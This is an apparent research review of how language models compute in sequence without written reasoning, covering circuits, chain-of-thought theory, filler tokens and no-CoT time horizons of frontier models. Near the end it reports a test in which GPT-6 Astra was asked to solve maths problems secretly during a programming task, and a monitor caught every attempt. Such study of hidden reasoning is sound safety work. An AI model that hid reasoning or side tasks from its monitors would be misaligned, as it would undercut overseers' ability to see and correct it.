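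The trained model's attention weights followed this decay and depended very little on which tokens were in the text. Attention added vectors in three directions, one per token, towards the corners of the belief triangle. This is better evidence about the mechanism than an accurate probe, because the equation predicts both the result and the attention pattern and vectors that produce it.

When x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's effect should change sign with each step. A single head can't produce this alternation because attention weights are never negative, but Piotrowski and colleagues show that several heads can do so by adding their outputs.

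The sum isn't quite right, because the tokens' meanings depend on one another. The MLP brings it much closer to the ideal belief. So a distributed computation can end with a state that is easy to read at one site. Mozer and colleagues cite both belief-state studies as cases where a long series of updates reduces to a single function of the starting state and all the tokens. Reading the right belief with a probe after every token doesn't show whether the model computed it this way or by updating its previous belief.

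### Adding without an addition algorithm

When a language model solves a short arithmetic problem without written steps, even the final result may come from many partial answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced much of this computation to a small set of MLP neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a number falling within a certain range, and raises the probability of the answers that fit the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a bag of heuristics.

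For 36 + 59, one neuron might boost answers in the nineties, and another might boost answers ending in 5. Most of the answers each neuron boosts are wrong, but both boost 95. Neither neuron's contribution corresponds to a step in adding the units, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Many unreliable contributions add up to a reliable result, much as they do with the narrow rules in the Othello model.

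Lindsey and colleagues found a more organised version of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other computes its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. The estimate can be rough. If it narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, only 95 ends in 5.

Whether this computation counts as distributed depends on the quantity. The sum isn't represented in any one place until the two paths meet, but the last digit is an intermediate result with its own features, and it could pass the tests for a stored result. Editing those features should change the final digit of the answer but not its rough size. A researcher who looked only for the complete sum might conclude that the model has no intermediate results, when it has only divided the problem differently from the method taught in school.

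This could also explain Merin's finding that Qwen2.5-7B makes little use of a stored b in problems like "a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3". The model may have recomputed b late or used a memorised table, but it may instead have produced the answer with a group of neurons that each respond to a pattern in the three numbers.

### Self-repair after ablation

Blocking a component is a less decisive test than it may seem, because language models can partly compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that in experiments on factual recall, knocking out one attention layer caused another to have a larger effect on the answer.

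Small damage therefore doesn't show that the removed component was unimportant. It may have supplied most of the answer in the intact model, while the compensating layer contributed little. *The Hydra Effect* points out that this makes it unclear which component is responsible for the output, and that ranking components by how much damage removing them causes will misrepresent how the intact network works.

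Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect across several model families and sizes by removing individual attention heads on ordinary training text. They found it widespread, but the repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the model overcorrected, leaving the answer with more support than before the head was removed.

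Some of this repair needs no backup mechanism. Before the final prediction, the network rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a length of 10 to a length of 8, everything left in it counts for 25% more. Rushing and Nanda identify this rescaling as one source of self-repair. Another source, which they call anti-erasure, comes from a small number of neurons. Suppose a head adds 10 units of support for a word, and later neurons normally cancel 4 of them. Without the head, those neurons have nothing to cancel, so the word loses 6 units rather than 10.

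It's odd that a model would learn to survive damage that never happens in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest one possible reason: each layer makes a small improvement to the current prediction, so if an earlier layer contributes less than usual, later layers have more left to correct. They present this as speculation, though it would fit how the representation of the board in Othello gradually improves across layers.

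Swapping in a different value avoids part of the problem. If the new vector is about as long as the old one, the final rescaling hardly changes, and it would not turn an edited 9 back into a 7. The edit can still fail if later layers recompute b from the original numbers in the text, as happened with the disc at C4.

The same uncertainty applies to the neurons that Singh and colleagues silenced. After the ablation, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the positions outside the centre. Other neurons may have recognised the pattern all along, or they may have contributed more only because the usual ones were silenced. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure what the other neurons contribute before and after the ablation.

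## Chain of thought as written memory

In the Hangman tests, models that had been answering without a fixed word played well once they had the word in writing. A chain of thought, the steps a model writes before its answer, can keep any intermediate result in writing in the same way. It also removes the depth limit of a single forward pass.

Under the access rule, later tokens can't directly use anything the network computes in its last layer, but written tokens can carry results forward. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token and appends it to the text, and on the next run that token enters at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again.

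Take a program that keeps changing one variable:

`b = 3; b = b + 4; b = b * 2; b = b - 5; b = ?`

Suppose the model has 12 layers, works through the updates in order and needs three layers for each. The numbers are invented, but they show the difference:

| Update | New value | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| `b + 4` | 7 | Ready after layer 3 | Ready after layer 3 of the run that writes 7 |
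| `b * 2` | 14 | Ready after layer 6 | Ready after layer 3 of the run that writes 14 |
| `b - 5` | 9 | Ready after layer 9 | Ready after layer 3 of the run that writes 9 |

Without written steps, a fourth update would use the last three layers and leave none to carry the result to the end of the text. Writing the steps out lets the model make a hundredth update with no more layers than the first. In general, writing T tokens before the answer raises the longest possible chain of computation from L layers to L(T + 1).

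However, only the token itself returns to the first layer. A token from a vocabulary of 130,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it may contain thousands of numbers. Later tokens can still read what the earlier run left in the KV cache, subject to the usual access rule. Old values of b also stay in the text, so an attention head has to find the newest one.

### What written steps add in theory

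Pérez and colleagues proved that a transformer can compute anything a Turing machine can if it writes enough steps. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a fixed set of internal states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran note in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) that the proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision and hard attention, where an attention head reads only the highest-scoring position. A single number of unlimited precision could hold an entire text, which isn't possible in a real network.

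Later proofs need much less precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, outlines the usual construction, in which the transformer writes tokens that record each step of the machine, including which way the head moved. The text never contains an up-to-date copy of the tape. The transformer finds the head by adding up all the moves so far. After right, right, left, right, for example, the head is two cells to the right of its start. Attention can then retrieve the last symbol written at that cell. So the construction stores the machine's state but recomputes the head's position at every step.

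Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), worked out how the number of written steps limits what a transformer can do. For an input of n tokens and t written steps, where t is at least n, they proved that

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2)$$

TIME(t) contains the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) contains those that a transformer can solve with about t written tokens. The tilde means "up to logarithmic factors". Simulating the transformer takes longer because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The proof assumes numbers with O(log(n + t)) bits, heads that split their attention evenly among the highest-scoring positions, and a modified form of layer normalisation.

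A few written steps don't help much:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems in L, which need only a logarithmic amount of memory |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, but nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages, for which memory proportional to the input is enough |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

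L is relatively close to TC0, the limit for a single forward pass, so a logarithmic number of steps may add little. A linear number of steps is enough to compose sequences of permutations of five objects, whatever the sequence length. A polynomial number is enough to solve systems of linear equations, which a single pass probably cannot do. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also summarises the polynomial case.

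Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for even less precise numbers. If each number is stored in a constant number of bits, a transformer of fixed depth that writes no steps can solve only problems in AC0, a class that is smaller than TC0 and does not include parity. With T written steps, and vectors whose size grows only with log n, the transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. It writes the output of one gate at a time, reading that gate's inputs from the text. They also trained models on permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, where each step needs the one before. Written steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in shallow models.

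More steps also keep adding power. Le and colleagues proved that for any ε above zero and any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, a transformer can solve strictly more problems with $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps than with r(n). The proof doesn't depend on unproved conjectures such as TC0 being smaller than P. A weaker version follows from the formula above. If a transformer could solve no more problems with t⁹ steps than with t, then a Turing machine could solve no more with t⁹ steps than with t³, which contradicts a theorem from the 1960s. Le and colleagues get the stronger result by padding the inputs with blank symbols, so that the same number of steps counts as fewer relative to the input's length.

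### The circuit that updates a written state

These proofs are about weights that someone could choose by hand. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines what a transformer learns in training. The experiments used three kinds of updates with 60 possible states each: addition modulo 60, even permutations of five objects, and an intermediate case that a fixed number of layers can handle in theory. The prompt lists all the updates, and the model then writes the state after each one.

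A GPT-2-style transformer learned all three tasks almost perfectly this way, on sequences up to 100 times as long as its number of layers. Standard transformers without written states failed on long sequences, even in the intermediate case. To test for shortcuts that use only the list of updates, Zhang and colleagues trained the model on sequences drawn from one subset of the updates and tested it on sequences that mixed all of them. It still made no errors, which is evidence against the counting shortcuts that other researchers had found for parity.

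To locate the circuit, they gave the model, for example, ten permutations and the first four states, so that the fifth state came next. They then replaced the output of one MLP or attention head with its output on another prompt that led to a different state. They measured the effect as

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(q') - P(q')}{P(q')} + \frac{P(q) - P^*(q)}{P^*(q)}\right]$$

Here q is the correct state for the original prompt, and q′ is the correct state for the other prompt. P and P* are the probabilities before and after the replacement. A component scores highly if replacing it makes q′ more likely and q less likely.

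The same components mattered at every written step. The first MLP, at the token for the current update, prepares that update for later layers. Attention heads carry it to the latest written state, although replacing any single head had little effect. The MLPs in the last few layers combine the update with that state to produce the next state. They work like a lookup table for the 3,600 combinations of update and state. The final MLP alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

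The model finishes each update in its last layer, so later tokens can use the result only if the model writes it out.

Zhang and colleagues matched 90% of the neurons in the final MLP to particular next states. Prompts that led to the same state activated nearly the same neurons, and prompts that led to different states activated nearly separate ones. They conclude that the model has recovered a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for moving between them. But the final MLP comes just before the output, so its activity would depend on the next state however the model computed it. The patching results are better evidence of how the model computes the state.

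The model could also learn to skip steps. When some states were randomly left out of the training data, probes at the latest token could decode the next three states, with later states appearing in higher layers. This suggests that the model can make up to three updates in one forward pass when the text omits the intermediate states.

However, the transformer didn't learn a method that works at any length. After training on sequences of up to 20 updates, it got 99% right at length 20, 87% at 22, 24% at 24 and none at 30. An LSTM trained on the same lengths stayed at 100%. Each update is no harder in a longer sequence, but the transformer also has to find the right entry in a longer list, which may be why it fails.

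### Reading a written result or deriving it again

The editing test for stored results also works on written text. If a model has written b = 7, we can change the 7 to a 9 and check whether the model uses the 9 or recomputes b from the original program.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting false states into the written steps. Errors before the latest state made almost no difference, but an error in the latest state cut accuracy on the next one to 1.7%, even though the prompt still contained all the updates. The model therefore relies on its latest written state instead of deriving it again. Its wrong answers were most likely the ones the false state implied, though accuracy alone doesn't confirm this.

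That reliance depends on training. When Zhang and colleagues included such errors in the training data, accuracy after a false latest state rose to 89.6%. Probes could then decode the true previous state at the false state's position. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves the true state from the preceding token, where it had already computed that state. Under the access rule, this is possible only if, after this training, the model computes the state before the last layer.

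Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, also found that written results affect what follows. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on synthetic tasks. Changing an intermediate value in the text changed the final output, and keeping only the intermediate results didn't reduce accuracy.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, are much harder to disrupt. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, mainly on 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve. They cut off each model's own reasoning at one of five points, changed it in one of seven ways and had the model continue eight times. Some changes were harmless, such as a correct step written by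 another model. Others added a wrong step or a false mathematical fact, or replaced a step with unrelated text.

In most conditions, the majority of the eight answers was still correct for nearly every problem. The strongest models kept over 99% accuracy after five wrong steps with reasoning in between. For example, after reading a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

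The written steps may still have an influence, because the models could read the problem and the correct steps before the change, and they often repaired the damage by writing more. Unrelated text from Wikipedia made the reasoning of QwQ-32B, one of the largest models, 167% longer, and a wrong step made it 16% longer. Longer reasoning isn't always a sign of repair, since Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much even after a harmless step.

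The wording of the written steps also influenced whether the model checked its work. Normally about 15% of sentences expressed doubt, and the share rose after most of the changes. But paraphrasing the reasoning so far, without changing its content, halved that share and caused the most consistent drop in accuracy. Adding "Wait" after a change generally helped, most of all when von Recum and colleagues had inserted the start of an unrelated chain of thought.

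*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) offers redundancy as another reason for the robustness. Changing or removing a single step rarely affected the answer, which the paper attributes to the model's ability to recover what it needs from other steps. As with copies inside the network, editing one copy of a result isn't a fair test if the text contains another. The permutation model had only one written copy of each state, so it couldn't recover from an error there.

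### Extra space without extra content

A written step adds both a result and another position at which the network can compute. Researchers separate these effects with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which contain no information about the problem.

Filler tokens add space for parallel computation but no serial depth. The dots are the same whatever the network computes, so they don't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. Even with a thousand dots, the computation passes through only L layers. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) explains that a transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens is still equivalent to a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, so it can't solve any problem outside TC0. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) later showed that filler lets transformers of fixed depth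 solve every problem in TC0. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), this requires precision that grows with the input, and constant precision limits them to AC0.

Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that a transformer with pause tokens, a type of filler, handled somewhat longer sequences than a standard transformer but still failed where the model with written states succeeded.

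Pfau and colleagues looked for a task where extra space should help. In their 3SUM task, the model gets a list of short tuples of digits and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, ignoring tens. For example, (0, 1), (1, 0) and (9, 9) add up to (10, 10), which counts as zero. A list of 12 tuples has 220 triples but only 66 pairs. The model can use a dot to add up one pair in one layer and look for a matching third tuple in the next. The pairs don't depend on one another, so the model can do this at all the dots at the same time.

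A four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, trained on 10 million examples, learned the task with or without filler when the lists had six tuples. With 12 tuples, its accuracy was 100% with filler and 66% without. The 66% was close to guessing, even though the version without filler had trained for five times as long.

To test whether the model used the dots to compute its answer, Pfau and colleagues froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This makes sense because the model had about two dots for every pair.

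In a second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model must count the pairs that add up to zero, but the digits are disguised and the input shows how only at the end, so the model can't start on the pairs while it first reads the list. Here the filler was the disguised list again, with dots in between. The best model got 93.6% with filler, 78.7% without and 95.1% with written steps.

Learning to use the filler dots was difficult. In 3SUM, half of the training examples contained filler and the other half contained the written-out sum of each pair, which showed the model a method that works in parallel. Training on filler alone left accuracy at about 71% for lists of 14, the same as without filler. Training on written steps that depended on earlier steps also failed to transfer to filler in eight of nine runs, and in the ninth the model barely used the dots. Steps in ordinary written reasoning mostly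 depend on earlier ones, so in 2024 there was little reason to expect language models to learn to use filler.

### Filler in large language models

In early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler, as expected. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, later found that newer models do benefit, even without being trained to use it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that he raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34% by adding a count from 1 to 300 before the answer.

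Brauer and colleagues found gains in two open-weight models, which allowed them to look inside. They gave the models five examples that contained filler, then asked a question and added dots, numbers or letters before the answer:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 without filler | DeepSeek V3 with filler | Kimi K2 without filler | Kimi K2 with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the atomic numbers of two elements, or two similar facts | 21% | 24% | 27% | 36% |
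| Give a letter from the name of a city or element that the model has to identify first | 61% | 70% | 69% | 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 18% | 36% |

The type and amount of filler vary between the entries, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they are. Filler before the question didn't help, as we'd expect if the models use filler to work on the question.

To test whether the dots causally affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues used questions that add a number to a recalled fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. They took two questions with the same number but different facts, and copied the keys and values at 100 dots from the first question's run into the second's. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place in the second run's ranking of possible next tokens, but it became the model's output only 13% of the time. So the dots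 store results that affect the answer, but the model can also reach the answer in other ways.

On questions with two facts, the logit lens showed the first fact at early dots and the second at later ones. Copying only the 12 positions where the first fact was most readable had 93% of the effect of copying them all.

The equations show how filler differs from written steps. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 works through the chain at the answer token, with earlier quantities readable in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 filler dots, the quantities appear in the same layer order but are spread across the dots. With written steps, each quantity appears just before the model writes it. Brauer and colleagues caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task. But the pattern is what we'd expect if filler gives the model more places to run the same short computation, while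 writing lets it start again from the first layer. This also explains how filler can help with a sequential problem, since the chain has only a few steps and the model has about 60 layers, so it didn't need more depth.

A gain from filler doesn't always mean that the model computes something in the filler tokens. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points, but the best filler depended on the model, the task and the number of examples in the prompt. On multiplication without examples, Qwen3-235B still benefited when they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, so the model couldn't have used those tokens to work on the question. They suggest that the filler may instead change where the model directs its attention, or help by shifting the position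 of the answer.

### Repeating the prompt

Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem can help. Repetition gives the model extra space, but its main benefit may be that the model can use the question while processing the second copy of the text. It can't do this in the first copy if the question comes afterwards, because tokens can't attend to later tokens.

In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models in February and March 2025 by giving them the whole prompt twice. When the models answered without written reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions improved more when the options came before the question. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97% on a test that asked for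 the 25th name in a list of 50, with the request after the list.

Adding the same length in dots didn't help, so the extra space alone can't explain these gains. DeepSeek V3, one of the models Leviathan and colleagues tested, did benefit from dots in Brauer and colleagues' tests. But those tests used different tasks and showed the model examples with filler, while Leviathan and colleagues told the model that the dots were irrelevant and asked it to ignore them.

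Repeating the prompt made little difference when the models wrote out their reasoning, with 5 improvements, 1 decline and 22 results without a significant change. Leviathan and colleagues point out that written reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt anyway.

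## How many steps current models take without writing them down

Filler tokens and repeated prompts can help a model that has to answer immediately, but neither lets it carry a result from its last layer back to its first. Outside researchers have no access to the activations of the largest commercial models, so they can measure how much these models can do under this restriction only by looking at their answers. They ask questions that seem to need several steps, make sure the model writes nothing before its answer, and count how often it is right.

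### From two hops to three

Fairly small models struggle even with two steps. The simplest two-hop test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) requires a model to follow a link and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered about 50% correctly, and every other configuration stayed within 5 points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

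Commercial models do better. Ryan Greenblatt built a set of chained questions from facts that models already know. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones with filler, or 18% of the three-hop ones without it. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% of the two-hop questions and 7% of the three-hop ones.

The third hop seems to be harder than the first two. If every hop had the same independent chance of success, a model that answered 60% of two-hop questions correctly would get each hop right about 77% of the time and answer 46% of three-hop questions correctly. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives 17% on three hops. Both models scored below these predictions, as we'd expect if later lookups have fewer layers left, although the questions also differ in other ways.

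### Measuring difficulty in human minutes

Counting hops works only for chained questions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, uses time horizons to compare models across many kinds of task when they work without a chain of thought (CoT). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it gets right half the time. The paper tests 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that include maths, coding, general knowledge and finding messages hidden in text.

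The human time is the average that a person needs with a calculator, pencil and paper, but no language model. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and Ward and colleagues ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the time after seeing examples of how long people took on other questions. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

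Here t is the time a human takes to answer a question, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The number b determines how quickly accuracy falls as t increases.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues calculated the interval by repeating the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the benchmarks, questions and model runs, while varying the human times. The doubling time was similar when they used only questions with measured human times. It ranged from 246 to 387 days across subject areas.

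They also measured difficulty in reasoning tokens instead of human time. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, attempted each question eight times, and they took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt as the question's difficulty. They dropped questions it never solved. GPT-5.5's horizon on this scale was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days (341 to 571). This interval is narrower partly because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the token counts.

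Earlier research on software tasks found a doubling time of 182 days for models that could write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues found that the trends with and without written reasoning separated after GPT-4, and attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

Some of the questions test recall, so memorised answers can raise a model's score. But reasoning models may have had little training in answering immediately, and better prompts might improve their results, so Ward and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on what models can do without visible reasoning.

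Three minutes of human work also can't be converted into a number of sequential steps, because a transformer can do in parallel some of what a person does in order. A model's horizon could therefore grow because the model has learned more or does more in parallel, even if its longest chain of dependent steps stays the same.

### The 30-minute estimate for GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues extrapolated their trend to about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have passed the 7-minute mark well ahead of time.

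The widely repeated figure of 30 minutes comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the institute measured a 50% horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition maths problems, up from 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At one doubling every 373 days, that increase would take a little over three years.

The institute had limited time for testing and warned that contamination (test problems, or close copies, in the training data) may have inflated the estimate. A model could remember the answer to a 30-minute problem without doing 30 minutes' worth of reasoning.

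OpenAI's own tests also showed a large improvement in Astra's performance when it was not allowed to reason before answering. The gains included tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot reason in the text of its answer instead.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a broader test, using 37 of the benchmarks from Ward and colleagues' study. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, so the suite no longer had enough long, difficult tasks to determine where it starts to fail. The estimate then depends heavily on how researchers deal with the missing tasks:

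| Benchmarks included | Astra's estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 with short answers | 2.5 hours |
| The same 31, plus ten imaginary benchmarks on which Astra scores zero | 19 minutes |
| Only those with short answers that Astra hasn't saturated | 9 minutes |

The first estimate is hard to trust because its resampled interval runs from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task in the suite, and its fitted curve implies Astra would solve about a quarter of tasks that take people 96 hours. The imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, give a more plausible curve and an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. Leaving out the saturated benchmarks probably makes the estimate too low, because it discards the tasks Astra does best.

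The post's final estimate is 8 minutes to 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, which it describes as in line with the institute's result. But one reader objected that nothing in the data shows that Astra would fail every task longer than two hours. The reader thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success doesn't fall with task length in the way the curve assumes. If it had one, the reader argued, it would be above 8 minutes. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles, so it would probably fail longer versions of them too. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary benchmarks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

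The objection about the shape of the curve seems right, because Astra improved on GPT-5.5 much more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy rose from 39% to 77% on competition maths and from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles, but only from 25% to 31% on sudoku. On kenken, another number puzzle, it rose from 3% to 15%, and Astra's horizon was about 15 seconds.

The maths results are the most comparable to the institute's. Resampling gave a median horizon of 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41, so the two estimates agree fairly well. This agreement doesn't rule out contamination, because both tests use competition problems, whose solutions the models may have memorised. The larger gains on several non-mathematical benchmarks are better evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. Ward and colleagues also keep their datasets off the public internet to make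 contamination less likely.

A 50% horizon also says little about what a model can do reliably. Setting the accuracy in the curve to 80% gives:

$$t_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/b}$$

With the imaginary benchmarks included, b is about 0.55, so the 80% horizon is about a twelfth of the 50% horizon, or 1.5 minutes for Astra. Even the 50% horizon was uncertain for GPT-5.5, with an estimate of 3 minutes and an interval of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Individual benchmarks therefore give a more convincing comparison of the two models than the ratio of their horizons.

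Astra still has to write out its reasoning on harder problems. OpenAI selected maths problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 output tokens to solve, then asked it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw all of its reasoning and actions always detected this.

### Questions written to avoid contamination

Subramani at first suspected that the 30-minute figure came from training on the test problems. To check, he wrote new questions and gave them to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran each of 24 prompts at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

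One group of questions is especially useful because each longer question contains the shorter ones. The shortest asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom Belgrade's airport is named. The longer questions describe Belgrade indirectly. If we count finding the inventor as one step, the results are:

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
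|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The last step is the most informative because Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the fall from 62% to 20% probably comes from the length of the chain. But this is a single chain, and 20% represents four correct answers. The difference between 70% and 62% is only four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance.

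From all his prompts, Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. He describes the tests as unsystematic and notes that the hop counts on his charts may be off by one. He picked the questions in the table from a larger set because he found them instructive, and Sol did badly on all of them. Running a question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers it, but not how well the model would do on other questions of the same length.

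Another pair of questions shows how much the content matters. Both ask for a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a grain. One question identifies the grain through a drink, and the other identifies the drink through the flag of the country it comes from. Astra answered both correctly in all 20 runs, so the extra steps did not reduce its accuracy. It may have performed them, or it may have gone directly from the country to the grain, since the two are closely associated. Neither model ever managed to decode a message from one worked example of the code, which is a different kind of problem.

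OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample, and no reasoning appeared in the output. Outsiders can't verify that count because it comes from OpenAI. Subramani also points to Astra's mistakes on the hardest questions, which he thinks hidden reasoning would have prevented. In the larger test on 37 benchmarks, the interface also reported no hidden reasoning in any of about 71,000 samples from the experiments with and without filler. Filler still helped Astra in those experiments, by about 12 percentage points on competition maths.

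Because the questions were new, Astra is very unlikely to have memorised complete answers, but it may still have used shortcuts within a chain. For example, a model might associate the lower Danube with Belgrade without identifying which capitals lie on the river. The questions in the table also share their last few steps, so a single learned shortcut could improve several results.

Subramani suspects that Astra's architecture is part of the explanation, because press coverage, including Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), has linked it to designs that run a block of layers several times. His tests can't confirm this, since Astra and Sol may also differ in their training and in how well they know the facts.

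### Long calculations and their shortcuts

Arithmetic problems are easier to lengthen than fact questions, because a longer fact question needs more facts that fit together and that the model has learned. An informal benchmark called LatentMathBench uses randomly generated programs with small numbers, like the three-line program but longer. Each line changes one variable using earlier values, and the model has to give the final value of one of them. Because the programs are random, the exact program is very unlikely to have appeared in training.

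In the first version, the longest programs Astra could handle at 50% accuracy were about four times as long as those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and about seven times as long as those for GPT-4. All accepted answers had zero reported reasoning tokens. This seemed to show that Astra could perform far more operations in sequence than earlier models.

The author later found that Astra could predict the results of some long programs without carrying out every step. This happened in programs that had many lines but only one variable. Multiplication and division make some results much more likely than others, and can make earlier steps irrelevant. Take this program:

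`b = 2; b = b + 3; b = b * 2; b = b - 1; b = b // 5; b = ?`

The last operation divides by 5 and discards the remainder. The value before it is 9, but any value from 5 to 9 would give the same answer, 1, so a model with only a rough estimate of that value could still answer correctly. Multiplying by zero would make the earlier steps irrelevant, and a model that guessed small numbers would often be right after several divisions.

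The author therefore made two new versions. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which compares the binary digits of two numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ. These operations can produce any value, so the answer can't be guessed from the most obvious patterns. Every model did worse on the new versions. Astra's lead shrank, but Astra still handled programs about three times as long as the other models could. The author thinks the single-variable version with exclusive or is the best test of sequential calculation, and that the original measured a mixture of sequential and parallel work.

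Even the corrected versions don't show that a model performs a separate sequential operation for each line. Swaps can be merged in pairs, like the permutations that Li, Guo and Andreas studied, and so can additions and exclusive ors if the variable has a limited range. Merged this way, a program four times as long takes two more rounds. It is unknown whether Astra does anything like this, but a threefold or fourfold increase in program length doesn't imply a similar increase in the number of sequential operations.

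The same applies to one of the most impressive results on the 37 benchmarks. On N-hop lookup, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, including those with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. If the links can be joined in pairs, four rounds are enough for ten hops. This result is compatible with Subramani's lower estimate of four or five hops, because his questions also require the model to recall uncommon facts at the right point in the chain.

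Behavioural scores also measure something different from opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research proposes as a proxy for unwritten sequential thinking. This depth depends on the model's architecture, not on what the model has learned. A new model can solve longer problems with the same depth if it has learned a better method, or it can have much more depth and not use it.

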